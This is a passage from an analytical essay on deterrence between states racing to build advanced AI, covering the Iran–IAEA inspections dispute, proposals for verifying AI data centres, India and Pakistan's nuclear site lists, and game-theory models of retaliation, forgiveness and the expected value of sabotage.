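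Iran and the IAEA tried to repair the damage. On 9 September 2025 Iran's foreign minister and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites. Britain, France and Germany had already started a 30-day process to restore UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A November statement from the IAEA (2025) says that inspectors returned to many undamaged sites that autumn, but not to the bombed ones. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding access and information, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day. The British ambassador had argued that the resolution asked for "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution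 on Iran*. That may be true, but the agreement seems to have been too narrow to last, because it covered only inspections and brought Iran neither relief from sanctions nor protection from attack.

The same thing happened in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed their short-lived memorandum. Grossi said the memorandum gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Sanctions are unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)).

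### The uranium nobody can account for

The last good figures are for 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Grossi has said that the whole amount could make as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, so the unverified 8 kilograms would be less than a fifth of the amount needed for one bomb.

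The figure's age is a much bigger problem than the 8 kilograms. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, and by mid-November 2026 nobody had checked it for 17 months. The stockpile of 440.9 kilograms that news reports still say Iran "maintains" is an estimate for the day the bombing began. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the material survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

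Israel and the United States therefore lost their best means of finding out whether the bombing had worked. For Iran, that is a reason to shut inspectors out. Doing so takes little effort, hides the damage, and gives Iran something to trade for an end to sanctions and attacks. But it also leaves Iran unable to prove that it isn't building a bomb, and a rival that has to guess may assume the worst. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* described growing speculation about new strikes in November.

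### Whether Iran may keep inspectors out

In September, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He cited two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend an obligation if it has become impossible to perform or if the circumstances it rests on have fundamentally changed. He also noted that the IAEA left first.

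The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The four Western governments that sponsored the September resolution also cite Grossi's statement that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites.

Najafi's argument has weaknesses. He says Iran has neither stopped nor suspended its obligations, but its president signed a law suspending cooperation. The International Court of Justice accepts a change of circumstances as an excuse only in exceptional cases. The IAEA counts 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, and since February 2026 Iran has let inspectors into only the three at Bushehr. Damage can't explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of the others, though the danger of new strikes might.

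Iran's other argument is harder to dismiss. In November it told the board's members that it had no solid guarantee that inspection data would not be used "for further attacks", because the United States sits on the board and would see the data. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The worry has a precedent. In early 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Confidential IAEA reports also leak. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the one on Iran on 13 November, the day member states received it.

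The objection that inspections endanger inspectors and the objection that they help an attacker choose targets call for different remedies. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, so that no inspector would have to enter a tunnel. That would have dealt with the danger to inspectors but still required Iran to describe a plant whose location it may want to hide. Iran's atomic energy chief has since asked for an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). A protocol could set safe hours and routes for visits, but the United States could still use what inspectors had reported to choose targets.

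The Bushehr visits suggest that Iran is still bargaining. Inspectors went there again in September 2026, and Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran reaffirmed its commitment to resume full safeguards when conditions permit. President Masoud Pezeshkian made a similar commitment in September but tied inspections to a wider diplomatic deal (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). More worryingly, the Russian magazine *Profil* reported on 23 November that bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty were before Iran's parliament. Passing one of these bills or ending the Bushehr visits would suggest that Iran no longer expected to trade access for anything.

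### How an attack makes openness more expensive

Openness can reassure a rival that a programme is harmless, but it also shows the rival what to bomb. Suppose a state that hides its programme has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, and a poorly informed attacker would destroy 40 per cent of the programme. The expected loss is 8 per cent. If the state lets inspectors in, the chance of attack falls to 5 per cent, but a well-informed attacker would destroy 90 per cent of the programme. The expected loss is then 4.5 per cent, so in this example the state does better to let inspectors in.

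Now suppose that someone bombs an inspected programme in another country. The state may raise its estimate of its own chance of being attacked while open from 5 per cent to 10. Its expected loss from openness then rises to 9 per cent, which makes hiding slightly better, even though neither its own programme nor its rivals have changed. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one attack can lead countries that had no part in it to shut out inspectors.

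It is unclear what other governments learned from the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's main enrichment plants when the bombing began, which suggests that inspections don't protect a programme. But Iran had ended extra inspections in 2021, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. A cautious government could conclude that Iran should have been more open. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, tested a bomb in 2006 and has not been bombed since, which suggests that secrecy is safer. But its artillery could also reach Seoul, so secrecy may have done little to protect it.

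### Checks on AI projects, and which would survive

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors access to AI data centres, but researchers have proposed ways to check what goes on in them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a system with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights. The developer would keep a record of each training run detailed enough to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

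The snapshots need not reveal the model's weights, because a chip can store just a fingerprint, a short code calculated from them. If the developer later shows inspectors the weights, the inspectors can recalculate the code and check whether it matches.

Others have proposed checking where chips are by having each chip answer a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. The table compares these ideas with simpler methods. The last column is a forecast, since nobody has yet attacked a project under such checks.

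| Check | What a rival could learn | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large sites are and roughly how big | Continues without the owner's permission; smaller sites may escape notice |
| Register of chip sales | Who owns how many chips | Old sales records survive; smuggled or moved chips are missing |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each group of chips is | The owner can disconnect them |
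| Fingerprints and training records | How large a training run was and whether it broke agreed limits | Needs the owner's cooperation; copies kept abroad survive |
| Visits by inspectors | Layout, staff, security and perhaps research methods | Probably the first to stop |

The checks most likely to survive an attack are the least informative, much as satellite images could show vehicles at Isfahan but not their cargo. A large data centre is hard to hide, so its owner reveals little by admitting where it is. Showing how close the project is to its goal reveals far more, because under MAIM a rival could use that to decide when to strike. Inspectors could limit what they reveal by asking a narrow question, such as whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size, and reporting only yes or no.

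Another option is to keep recording during a crisis and show the results later. Iran tried this in 2021, when it left some of the IAEA's cameras running but kept the footage. The IAEA might still have restored its record until Iran removed the equipment the following year. An AI project could do better by sending each fingerprint to a neutral country as soon as a chip made it, so that bombing the data centre would not destroy the copies. But the copies would not help inspectors monitor a new cluster of unregistered chips, which is what an attacked state might build.

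### Whether rivals can see enough to deter each other

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM would be unreliable even if nobody shut out inspectors, because a state could still misjudge how close its rival is to superintelligence. It might see China buying chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing until it is too late.

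The commentary gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built far more cheaply than its American rivals.
- A breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence agencies to notice and governments to respond.
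- Work takes place in many companies and at many sites.
- The spying needed to watch a rival can also steal its methods, and so provoke the rival or help the spy's own side race ahead. The rival may answer with secrecy and false information.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They want states to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers, and they expect AI to help verify agreements once AI development no longer needs as many chips in one place. AI Frontiers objects that such tools may arrive too late. For now, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies mostly on espionage, which they consider fairly easy.

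The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks because R1 roughly caught up with leading American models and did not give China a decisive lead. It shows that intelligence agencies can misjudge how cheaply a rival can catch up, but a secret effort to get far ahead of everyone else would probably need many more chips and people, and so be easier to detect.

Deterrence also doesn't require perfect observation. A government planning a secret rush to superintelligence can't be sure what its rival has seen, and a fair chance of discovery may be enough to stop it. That makes missed projects less of a worry, but false alarms remain a problem. If a state might be attacked for building an ordinary cloud service, it gains less by holding back from superintelligence.

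According to AI Frontiers, China can observe American AI companies more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, partly because the American companies have lax security. Limited visibility may therefore be a bigger problem for Washington than for Beijing. An attack on an American project would probably lead the companies to tighten their security. China would then lose sight of the project just when it most needed to know whether the United States was preparing to retaliate or to race.

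### India and Pakistan's lists

India and Pakistan combined disclosure with protection. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. The two countries' leaders reached an informal understanding in 1985 and signed an agreement on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, they tell each other the latitude and longitude of the sites covered, which include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material.

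The agreement has no inspectors, and the lists are secret. After the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. An incomplete list matters less here than it would in an arms control treaty, because a state that omits a site mainly gives up a promise of protection for it.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists every year since, through the Kargil war of 1999, a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and air strikes in 2019. The hardest test came in May 2025, when they attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases led to rumours that India had also hit a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. The two countries exchanged lists as usual on 1 January 2026.

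All these conflicts were limited, and neither government is known to have believed during any of them that it could win by destroying the other's nuclear sites. Both countries have had nuclear weapons throughout, so fear of nuclear retaliation may explain their restraint better than the agreement does. Nobody knows whether the agreement would hold in a long war. It also hasn't been tested by any publicly known act of covert sabotage by one side against the other, although its broad wording seems to forbid that too.

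India and Pakistan can each punish the other for breaking their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Promises without enforcement have protected other states less well. Resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference describe armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter, but they did not stop the bombing of Iran.

The United States and China could exchange similar lists of large AI data centres. They would give away few secrets, and each would gain a promise that the other would not attack the sites on its list. But a promise that covered every data centre would remove the threat on which MAIM depends. The two governments could instead protect only sites where they allow checks on the size of training runs. This would leave hidden sites at risk and give each government a reason to open its largest ones. They would also have to decide whether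 to protect data centres that do military work, since leaving these out might exclude the most important AI projects, but protecting them would require each side to spare computers that its enemy was using to fight.

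## Testing whether an exchange will spiral: formal models

When an attacked state hides its project, a rival can more easily misread what the state does next. Game theorists have studied how much damage one misreading can do, mostly with a simple game that two players repeat many times. The game can't predict what a particular government will do, but it shows which rules of retaliation can recover from a mistake.

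### One false alarm between two states that copy each other

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Here cooperating means leaving the other state's AI project alone, and defecting means sabotaging it. With the usual payoffs, each state scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and its victim 0. In a single round, each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, the attacker may lose more from retaliation than it gained by attacking.

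The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament, and 14 competed. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player using it retaliates once for each attack and stops as soon as the other side stops. Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the strategy famous.

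Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose states A and B both play it, and A's training run fails by accident in round 1, but A believes B sabotaged the run.

| Round | State A | State B | Score (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Attacks, because of the false alarm | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Holds back, as B did in round 2 | Attacks in reply | 0, 5 |
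| 4 | Attacks in reply | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Holds back | Attacks in reply | 0, 5 |

After round 2, both states attack only in response to a real attack, but the feud continues until one of them makes another mistake. If the state whose turn it is to retaliate fails to notice the attack on it, peace returns. If the state whose turn it is to hold back wrongly believes it was attacked, both attack in the same round and keep attacking, each scoring 1 per round, until one of them fails to notice an attack.

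Suppose states miss real attacks as often as they imagine false ones. They then spend a quarter of the time at peace, half of it alternating and a quarter attacking each other simultaneously. The average score is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

compared with 3 for unbroken peace. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the same result as the plain average of the four payoffs.

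The error rate does not appear in this calculation. If each state misreads 1 per cent of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, but peace takes just as long to return. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise showed that tit-for-tat performs much worse even when errors are extremely rare. For two states that expect only a few rounds, the chance of an early false alarm therefore matters much more than the long-run average.

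The kind of error matters too. If a state is twice as likely to imagine an attack in a quiet round as to miss a real one, the average falls to about 1.9. If it is twice as likely to miss a real one, the average rises to about 2.6, because overlooked attacks end feuds. Iran's failure to recognise Stuxnet was bad for its centrifuges, but it also kept Iran from retaliating. (The calculation leaves out that a state which misses many attacks will probably suffer more of them.)

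States usually retaliate after an attack rather than moving at the same time as their enemy. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that a false alarm does more damage when players take turns like this. Each player copies the move just before its own, so after one mistaken attack, every move is an attack. If mistaken attacks and mistaken restraint are equally likely, the long-run average payoff falls to 2.

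### How often a state can safely forgive

A state can break the cycle by sometimes leaving an attack unanswered, a strategy game theorists call generous tit-for-tat. It decides at random which attacks to forgive, so that the other state can't know in advance. But if it forgives too often, the other state will attack deliberately.

The four payoffs are *T* = 5 (the temptation to attack), *R* = 3 (the reward for peace), *P* = 1 (the punishment when both attack) and *S* = 0 (the victim's score). The state forgives a share *q* of attacks.

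A rival that attacks once and then behaves gains *T* − *R* = 2 in the first round. In the next round the state retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the rival *R* − *S* = 3. The attack doesn't pay as long as

*q* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*) = 1/3.

A rival could also attack in every round. It would then score *T* whenever the state forgave it and *P* whenever the state did not. This is no better than peace if

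*q* ≤ (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*) = 1/2.

The state has to discourage both, so it can safely forgive at most one attack in three. If both states forgive one in three, a mistaken attack leads to two more on average before one of them forgives an attack.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes a 1992 computer simulation in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested generosity. They started with 99 randomly chosen strategies and added one that was almost identical to tit-for-tat. Strategies that scored well became more common. Near-tit-for-tat eventually spread and seemed about to win, but a more generous version then replaced it and drove everything else to extinction. Strict retaliation helped eliminate exploiters, and forgiveness did better once they were gone.

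In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar report experiments in which accidental bad outcomes also reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat. They recommend generosity.

Axelrod's advice was more cautious. He wrote that a generous rule works well when endless feuds are the main danger, but that too much forgiveness is harmful when others are good at exploiting it. He thought that retaliating roughly one for one would probably work in a wide range of settings.

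States already seem to forgive more than one attack in three, at least in cyberspace. About two-thirds of the operations that Valeriano and Jensen counted drew no cyber reply. Forgiving that many may still be safe, because most of those operations gained the attacker little. If *T* is only 3.5, a state can forgive 80 per cent of attacks under the formula. Sabotage that could decide an AI race would be far more tempting, so the record of mild cyberattacks is a poor guide to how much such sabotage a state could safely forgive.

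### Admitting a mistake

Contrite tit-for-tat makes the player that attacked by mistake responsible for ending the exchange. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player that attacks without provocation loses its good standing, and regains it by not attacking in the next round while the other retaliates. A player attacks only if it is in good standing and the other is not.

For example, suppose hackers in state A damage B's project without orders. Because A's government knows its side was at fault, it accepts one act of retaliation from B without replying, and both return to peace. In computer simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues with *T* at 5.5, 79 of 100 populations that began with constant attackers ended up playing contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it. The simulated players sometimes made the wrong move but never misread each other's moves.

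Contrition fails when one side misreads what the other did. If A's training run breaks down by accident and A blames B, A considers its retaliation justified. B knows that it did nothing, so it considers A's attack unprovoked and retaliates. A now thinks B has attacked twice without cause. Each believes that it is in good standing and that the other should accept punishment, so the feud continues as it does under tit-for-tat, at an average of 2.5 points a round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that contrition relies on public information about standing. Such information has been scarce in past covert sabotage, since states often deny attacks they ordered.

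Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrition restored cooperation even faster among players that had. The study modelled errors in carrying out a choice, so contrition suits an unauthorised attack, while generosity also helps when a failed training run is mistaken for sabotage.

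Evidence could make contrition more useful. If B shows A that a faulty chip ruined the training run, A can accept B's retaliation or offer compensation. But A's leaders would have to tell their public that they had attacked an innocent country, and B might have to reveal how it knew about the chip.

Neill describes another strategy, Firm But Fair, that avoids the argument over blame. A player using it retaliates only if the other side attacked while that player was holding back. Suppose players take turns, and a false alarm leads A to attack and B to reply. A lets the reply pass because it has just attacked, even if it still believes that B started the exchange. The exchange at Al Udeid ended in much the same way, because the United States let Iran's reply pass.

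However, Firm But Fair punishes a persistent attacker only half the time. With the payoffs above, such an attacker averages 3, the same as under peace, so a slightly greater temptation would make constant attacks worthwhile. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also finds that strategies succeed when they recover quickly from a mistake without letting attackers exploit them too much.

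### When each reply is a little larger than the last

In the prisoner's dilemma every attack is the same size, but real governments can retaliate with a larger attack than the one they suffered. If each side thinks an attack is 1.2 times as large as it was, and responds with 1.1 times what it thinks it suffered, each attack is 1.32 times as large as the one before.

| Move | Size of attack |
|---|---|
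| Original attack | 1.00 |
| First reply | 1.32 |
| Second | 1.74 |
| Third | 2.30 |
| Fourth | 3.04 |
| Fifth | 4.01 |

After five replies, the attacks are four times as large. Neither government has tried to escalate by more than a tenth in any one reply, and each would probably describe its replies as proportionate.

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) found the same pattern in people pressing on each other's fingers. Six pairs of volunteers alternated for eight turns. The experimenters told each person to press exactly as hard as the other had just done, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force still rose by an average of 38 per cent on each turn, and it rose significantly in every pair.

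Shergill and colleagues then tested 12 more people one at a time. These volunteers consistently pressed too hard when they used their own finger to match a force from a machine, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the machine. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts and weakens the feeling of a person's own movements, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

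A government launching missiles is much more like the person with the joystick. The experiment therefore doesn't show that states escalate by 38 per cent at a time, and the similarity to the 32 per cent in the example is a coincidence. But governments can misjudge for other reasons. They can inspect their own losses in detail but have to guess the enemy's, as Ukraine did after hitting Yandex's supercomputers.

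An exchange can also escalate only if the states keep replying. If both sides forgive a third of attacks and make every reply 1.32 times as large as the attack it answers, the expected size of the next attack is two-thirds of 1.32, or 0.88 times the last, so on average the exchange dies down. But the expected total damage is about eight times that of the original attack, compared with three times if each reply is the same size as the attack it answers. There is also a 13 per cent chance that the exchange reaches a fifth reply, which would be four times as large as the original attack.

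One side alone can stop the growth. If A keeps answering with 1.32 times what it suffered, B has to answer with less than 76 per cent of what it suffered. Because B overestimates the damage, it has to aim for less than 63 per cent of what it thinks it suffered. B's voters might consider that weak, even though any larger reply would make the exchange escalate.

The recorded exchanges escalate unevenly. Israel answered Iran's attack of April 2024 with one small strike, but responded much more heavily to its next attack, that October. A forecaster should therefore compare each reply with the previous one rather than assume that retaliation always grows.

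### How a defensive reply comes to look hostile

Two states can also drift towards war without either attacking the other. Robert Jervis described this spiral in 1976. One state arms out of fear, its rival takes this as a sign of hostility and arms too, and the first state concludes that its fear was justified. Each knows that its own aims are defensive and assumes the other knows this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites Jervis's related work on arms races, in which the danger is greatest when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI projects are hard to classify as offensive or defensive because the same model may find flaws in a country's own networks and in its rival's.

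Andrew Kydd (2005) treats mistrust as a probability. Suppose a state moves its AI project to hidden sites after being sabotaged. Its rival previously saw a 20 per cent chance that the state was planning to dominate others. The rival thinks an aggressive state would hide its project 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful state that had just been sabotaged would do so 60 per cent of the time. The move therefore raises the rival's suspicion only slightly, to 27 per cent.

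But if a third country carried out the sabotage and the rival never learned of it, the rival would see no reason for a peaceful state to hide, and might expect one to do so only 10 per cent of the time. The same move by the attacked state then raises the rival's suspicion to 69 per cent. If the attacked state keeps the sabotage secret to avoid public pressure, it also hides the best innocent explanation for its behaviour.

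Kydd's remedy is a gesture with drawbacks that a peaceful state can accept but an aggressive one would find too great. If the state lets foreigners check the size of its largest training runs, and a peaceful state is ten times as likely to do this as an aggressive one, the rival's suspicion that the state is aggressive falls from 69 per cent to 18 per cent. A speech about peaceful intentions reduces suspicion much less, because an aggressive state can give the same speech.

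Kydd also takes seriously the possibility that the suspicious rival is right. A state that hides its project, races ahead and refuses every check may be frightened, in which case firmness would be dangerous, or it may be trying to dominate, in which case reassurance would be dangerous. The kinds of checks the state accepts may help a government judge which case it faces, but the government cannot settle the question with mathematics or satellite photographs.

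Two recent proposals reach opposite conclusions about speed. In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger of miscalculation comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, so developing AGI faster could make the world more stable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack each other's projects. A shorter period would leave less time for false alarms, but it would also make each month's lead more valuable and leave less time to investigate. Kreps's argument looks weakest just after sabotage, when the attacked state most needs time to find out what happened.

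### Few rounds, rising stakes and a final winner

Forgiveness works because players care about future rounds, but an AI race may leave only a few. If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, since cooperation will collapse anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. States rarely know in advance which round will be the last, but they may expect it soon.

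The formula for safe forgiveness can include the probability *w* that another round follows. The threat of retaliation in the next round then counts for only *w* times as much. The table shows, for three levels of temptation, the highest share of attacks a state can forgive without making deliberate attacks worthwhile.

| Expected number of rounds | *T* = 3.5 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
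| Very many | 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 78% | 26% | 7% |
| 5 | 75% | 17% | Certain retaliation fails to deter |
| 3 | 70% | 0% | Certain retaliation fails to deter |

As a race nears its end, fewer rounds remain and the temptation probably rises, and both changes leave a state less room to be generous. Yet a mistaken reply would do the most harm at that point. In the lower right of the table, where stricter retaliation in kind does not solve the problem, the state needs to make the attack less profitable, for example by keeping copies of its model weights, or threaten something other than retaliation in kind.

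Abraham and colleagues model an AI race that could end in any round. Their two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated pace of development instead of choosing whether to sabotage each other, but they face the same difficulty. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The winner gets *A* and the loser *B*. A careful country wins with probability *x* if its rival accelerates, and acceleration imposes a shared cost *c* on both when AGI arrives. Until then, each careful country earns *C* a round, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. In the simplest version, in which each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, both stay careful if

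*h* / (1 − *h*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With *A* at 100, *B* at 20, *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 points when AGI arrives. If being careful earns 1 point more in each earlier round, restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 14 per cent. The assumption that careful countries earn more before AGI arrives seems optimistic, since faster development may also bring in more money. Without that advantage, restraint is stable only if the shared danger is at least as large as the gain from racing.

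In another modelled strategy, a country responds to a single breach by accelerating for ever. This threat deters deliberate cheating, but one false alarm would end cooperation permanently. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) simulates games with a deadline and error rates of 2, 10 and 30 per cent. Limited retaliation clearly did better than never forgiving, so unlimited retaliation is unwise even though a deadline makes generosity riskier.

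The greatest difference from the repeated game is that an AI race might produce a winner nobody can punish. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with a nuclear standoff. If a first strike costs *I*, disarms the enemy with probability *π* and otherwise brings retaliation costing *D*, it is worthwhile only for a prize greater than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the chance of success is 50 per cent, the prize has to exceed 102. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 910. Greater retaliation raises the threshold further. In the paper's AGI race, by contrast, a country doesn't make a catastrophe less likely by waiting, so it doesn't hold back even when the danger is terrible.

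That conclusion fits the race better than it fits sabotage, because a state whose data centre is bombed can usually bomb something in return. It would apply to sabotage only if the winner could also prevent retaliation. Delaney describes how the leader in the race might do this, using its AI first to interfere with rivals' AI work and then to build a military advantage. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, winning the race would not prevent retaliation, and a saboteur would still have to fear it.

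### More than two players, and models of AI sabotage

False alarms become more likely with more states, because each pair of states can produce one. Three states form three pairs and five form ten. If each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in a round, the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent with three states and 18 per cent with five. Feuds may also be harder to end, because an ally can join in or a third state can attack during a truce.

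*Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) studies a repeated game in which many players choose at once and sometimes make the wrong move by accident. In the usual form of this game, a player can't withdraw cooperation from one offender without withdrawing it from everyone. A state that responds to sabotage by speeding up its AI project has the same problem, because it threatens every competitor, including those that didn't attack it. Sabotaging the attacker in return would target one country, but a state that can't tell who attacked it can't follow the simple rule of copying the other player's last move.

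Few formal models treat AI sabotage directly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. In the single-round version, both countries sabotage each other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The paper then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, each of which makes the competition less stable. Adding the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation can create conditions for cooperation.

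Root's result on repeated rounds differs from the usual lesson that repetition helps players cooperate. The two are compatible if the stakes rise from round to round or an early advantage lets one side win outright, since the other side then can't count on a later chance to retaliate. These games therefore give relatively weak support to the belief that an AI race will calm down because the United States and China have to deal with each other for years.

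The case against answering every suspected attack is much stronger. It holds whether states move together or in turn, and it becomes more important when more players could be blamed by mistake. Even a state that would lose too much by forgiving a proven attack can wait for better evidence before deciding that it was attacked. The exact figures of 2.25 points and one attack in three are much less useful, because they depend on payoffs that nobody can measure for a real AI project.

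A change in the available weapons could also make small replies harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage would slow both sides down, but warns that the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so well protected that only missile strikes would work. A state would then have to choose between ignoring a rival's project and bombing it. Better security would make successful sabotage rarer, but the first attack to succeed might be too large for the victim to forgive.

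## Whether expected retaliation undermines the threat of sabotage

A state considering sabotage has to weigh the time its rival would lose against the time it could lose itself if the rival retaliates. Suppose an attack would delay the rival's AI project by 6 months, with a 70 per cent chance of a reply that delays the attacker's own project by 8. The expected gain is

6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4 months,

or about 12 days, before the attacker allows for any risk of war.

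The attack would usually leave the attacker worse off, which the average does not show. There is a 70% chance that the rival retaliates and the attacker ends up 2 months worse off against it than if it had done nothing. There is a 30% chance that the rival does not retaliate and the attacker gains 6 months.

### What changes the answer

The gain is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes can reverse it.

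| Change to the example | Expected gain in months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| A reply is 50 per cent likely | 2.0 |
| A reply is 80 per cent likely | −0.4 |
| The reply costs 4 months, because the attacker has dispersed its own project | 3.2 |
| The reply costs 10 months | −1.0 |
| The rival makes up 2 of its 6 lost months by working faster | −1.6 |
| The sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of failing, but the rival is just as likely to retaliate | −0.8 |

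The attack is no longer worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds 75 per cent (6 divided by 8). No intelligence service could reliably tell a 70 per cent chance of retaliation from a 75 per cent chance.

A small risk of war is also enough to outweigh the gain. If a government considers war as bad as losing four years in the race, a 1 per cent chance of war is as bad as losing about half a month, which is more than the gain. Most governments would presumably consider war with a nuclear power much worse than losing four years.

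Hiding the attack makes retaliation less likely, but it may not increase the attacker's expected gain. Suppose a corrupted training run delays the rival by only 2 months. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of blaming the right state, and a 70 per cent chance of retaliating if it does, the overall chance of retaliation is 21 per cent. If retaliation would still set the attacker back 8 months, the expected gain is about 0.3 months, slightly less than for the open attack. Secrecy would help more if the rival retaliated less severely against a smaller attack.

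The attacker also has to guess whom the victim will blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists or an AI.

The calculation so far counts a month of delay equally for both sides. Mueller's argument about sacrificing a weaker project suggests that a state that is losing the race may care only half as much about delays to its own project as about delays to its rival's. In that case, its expected gain is 3.2 months. A government that fears losing control of any advanced AI might welcome retaliation, because the two attacks together would delay AI by an expected 11.6 months.

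### The dispute over MAIM

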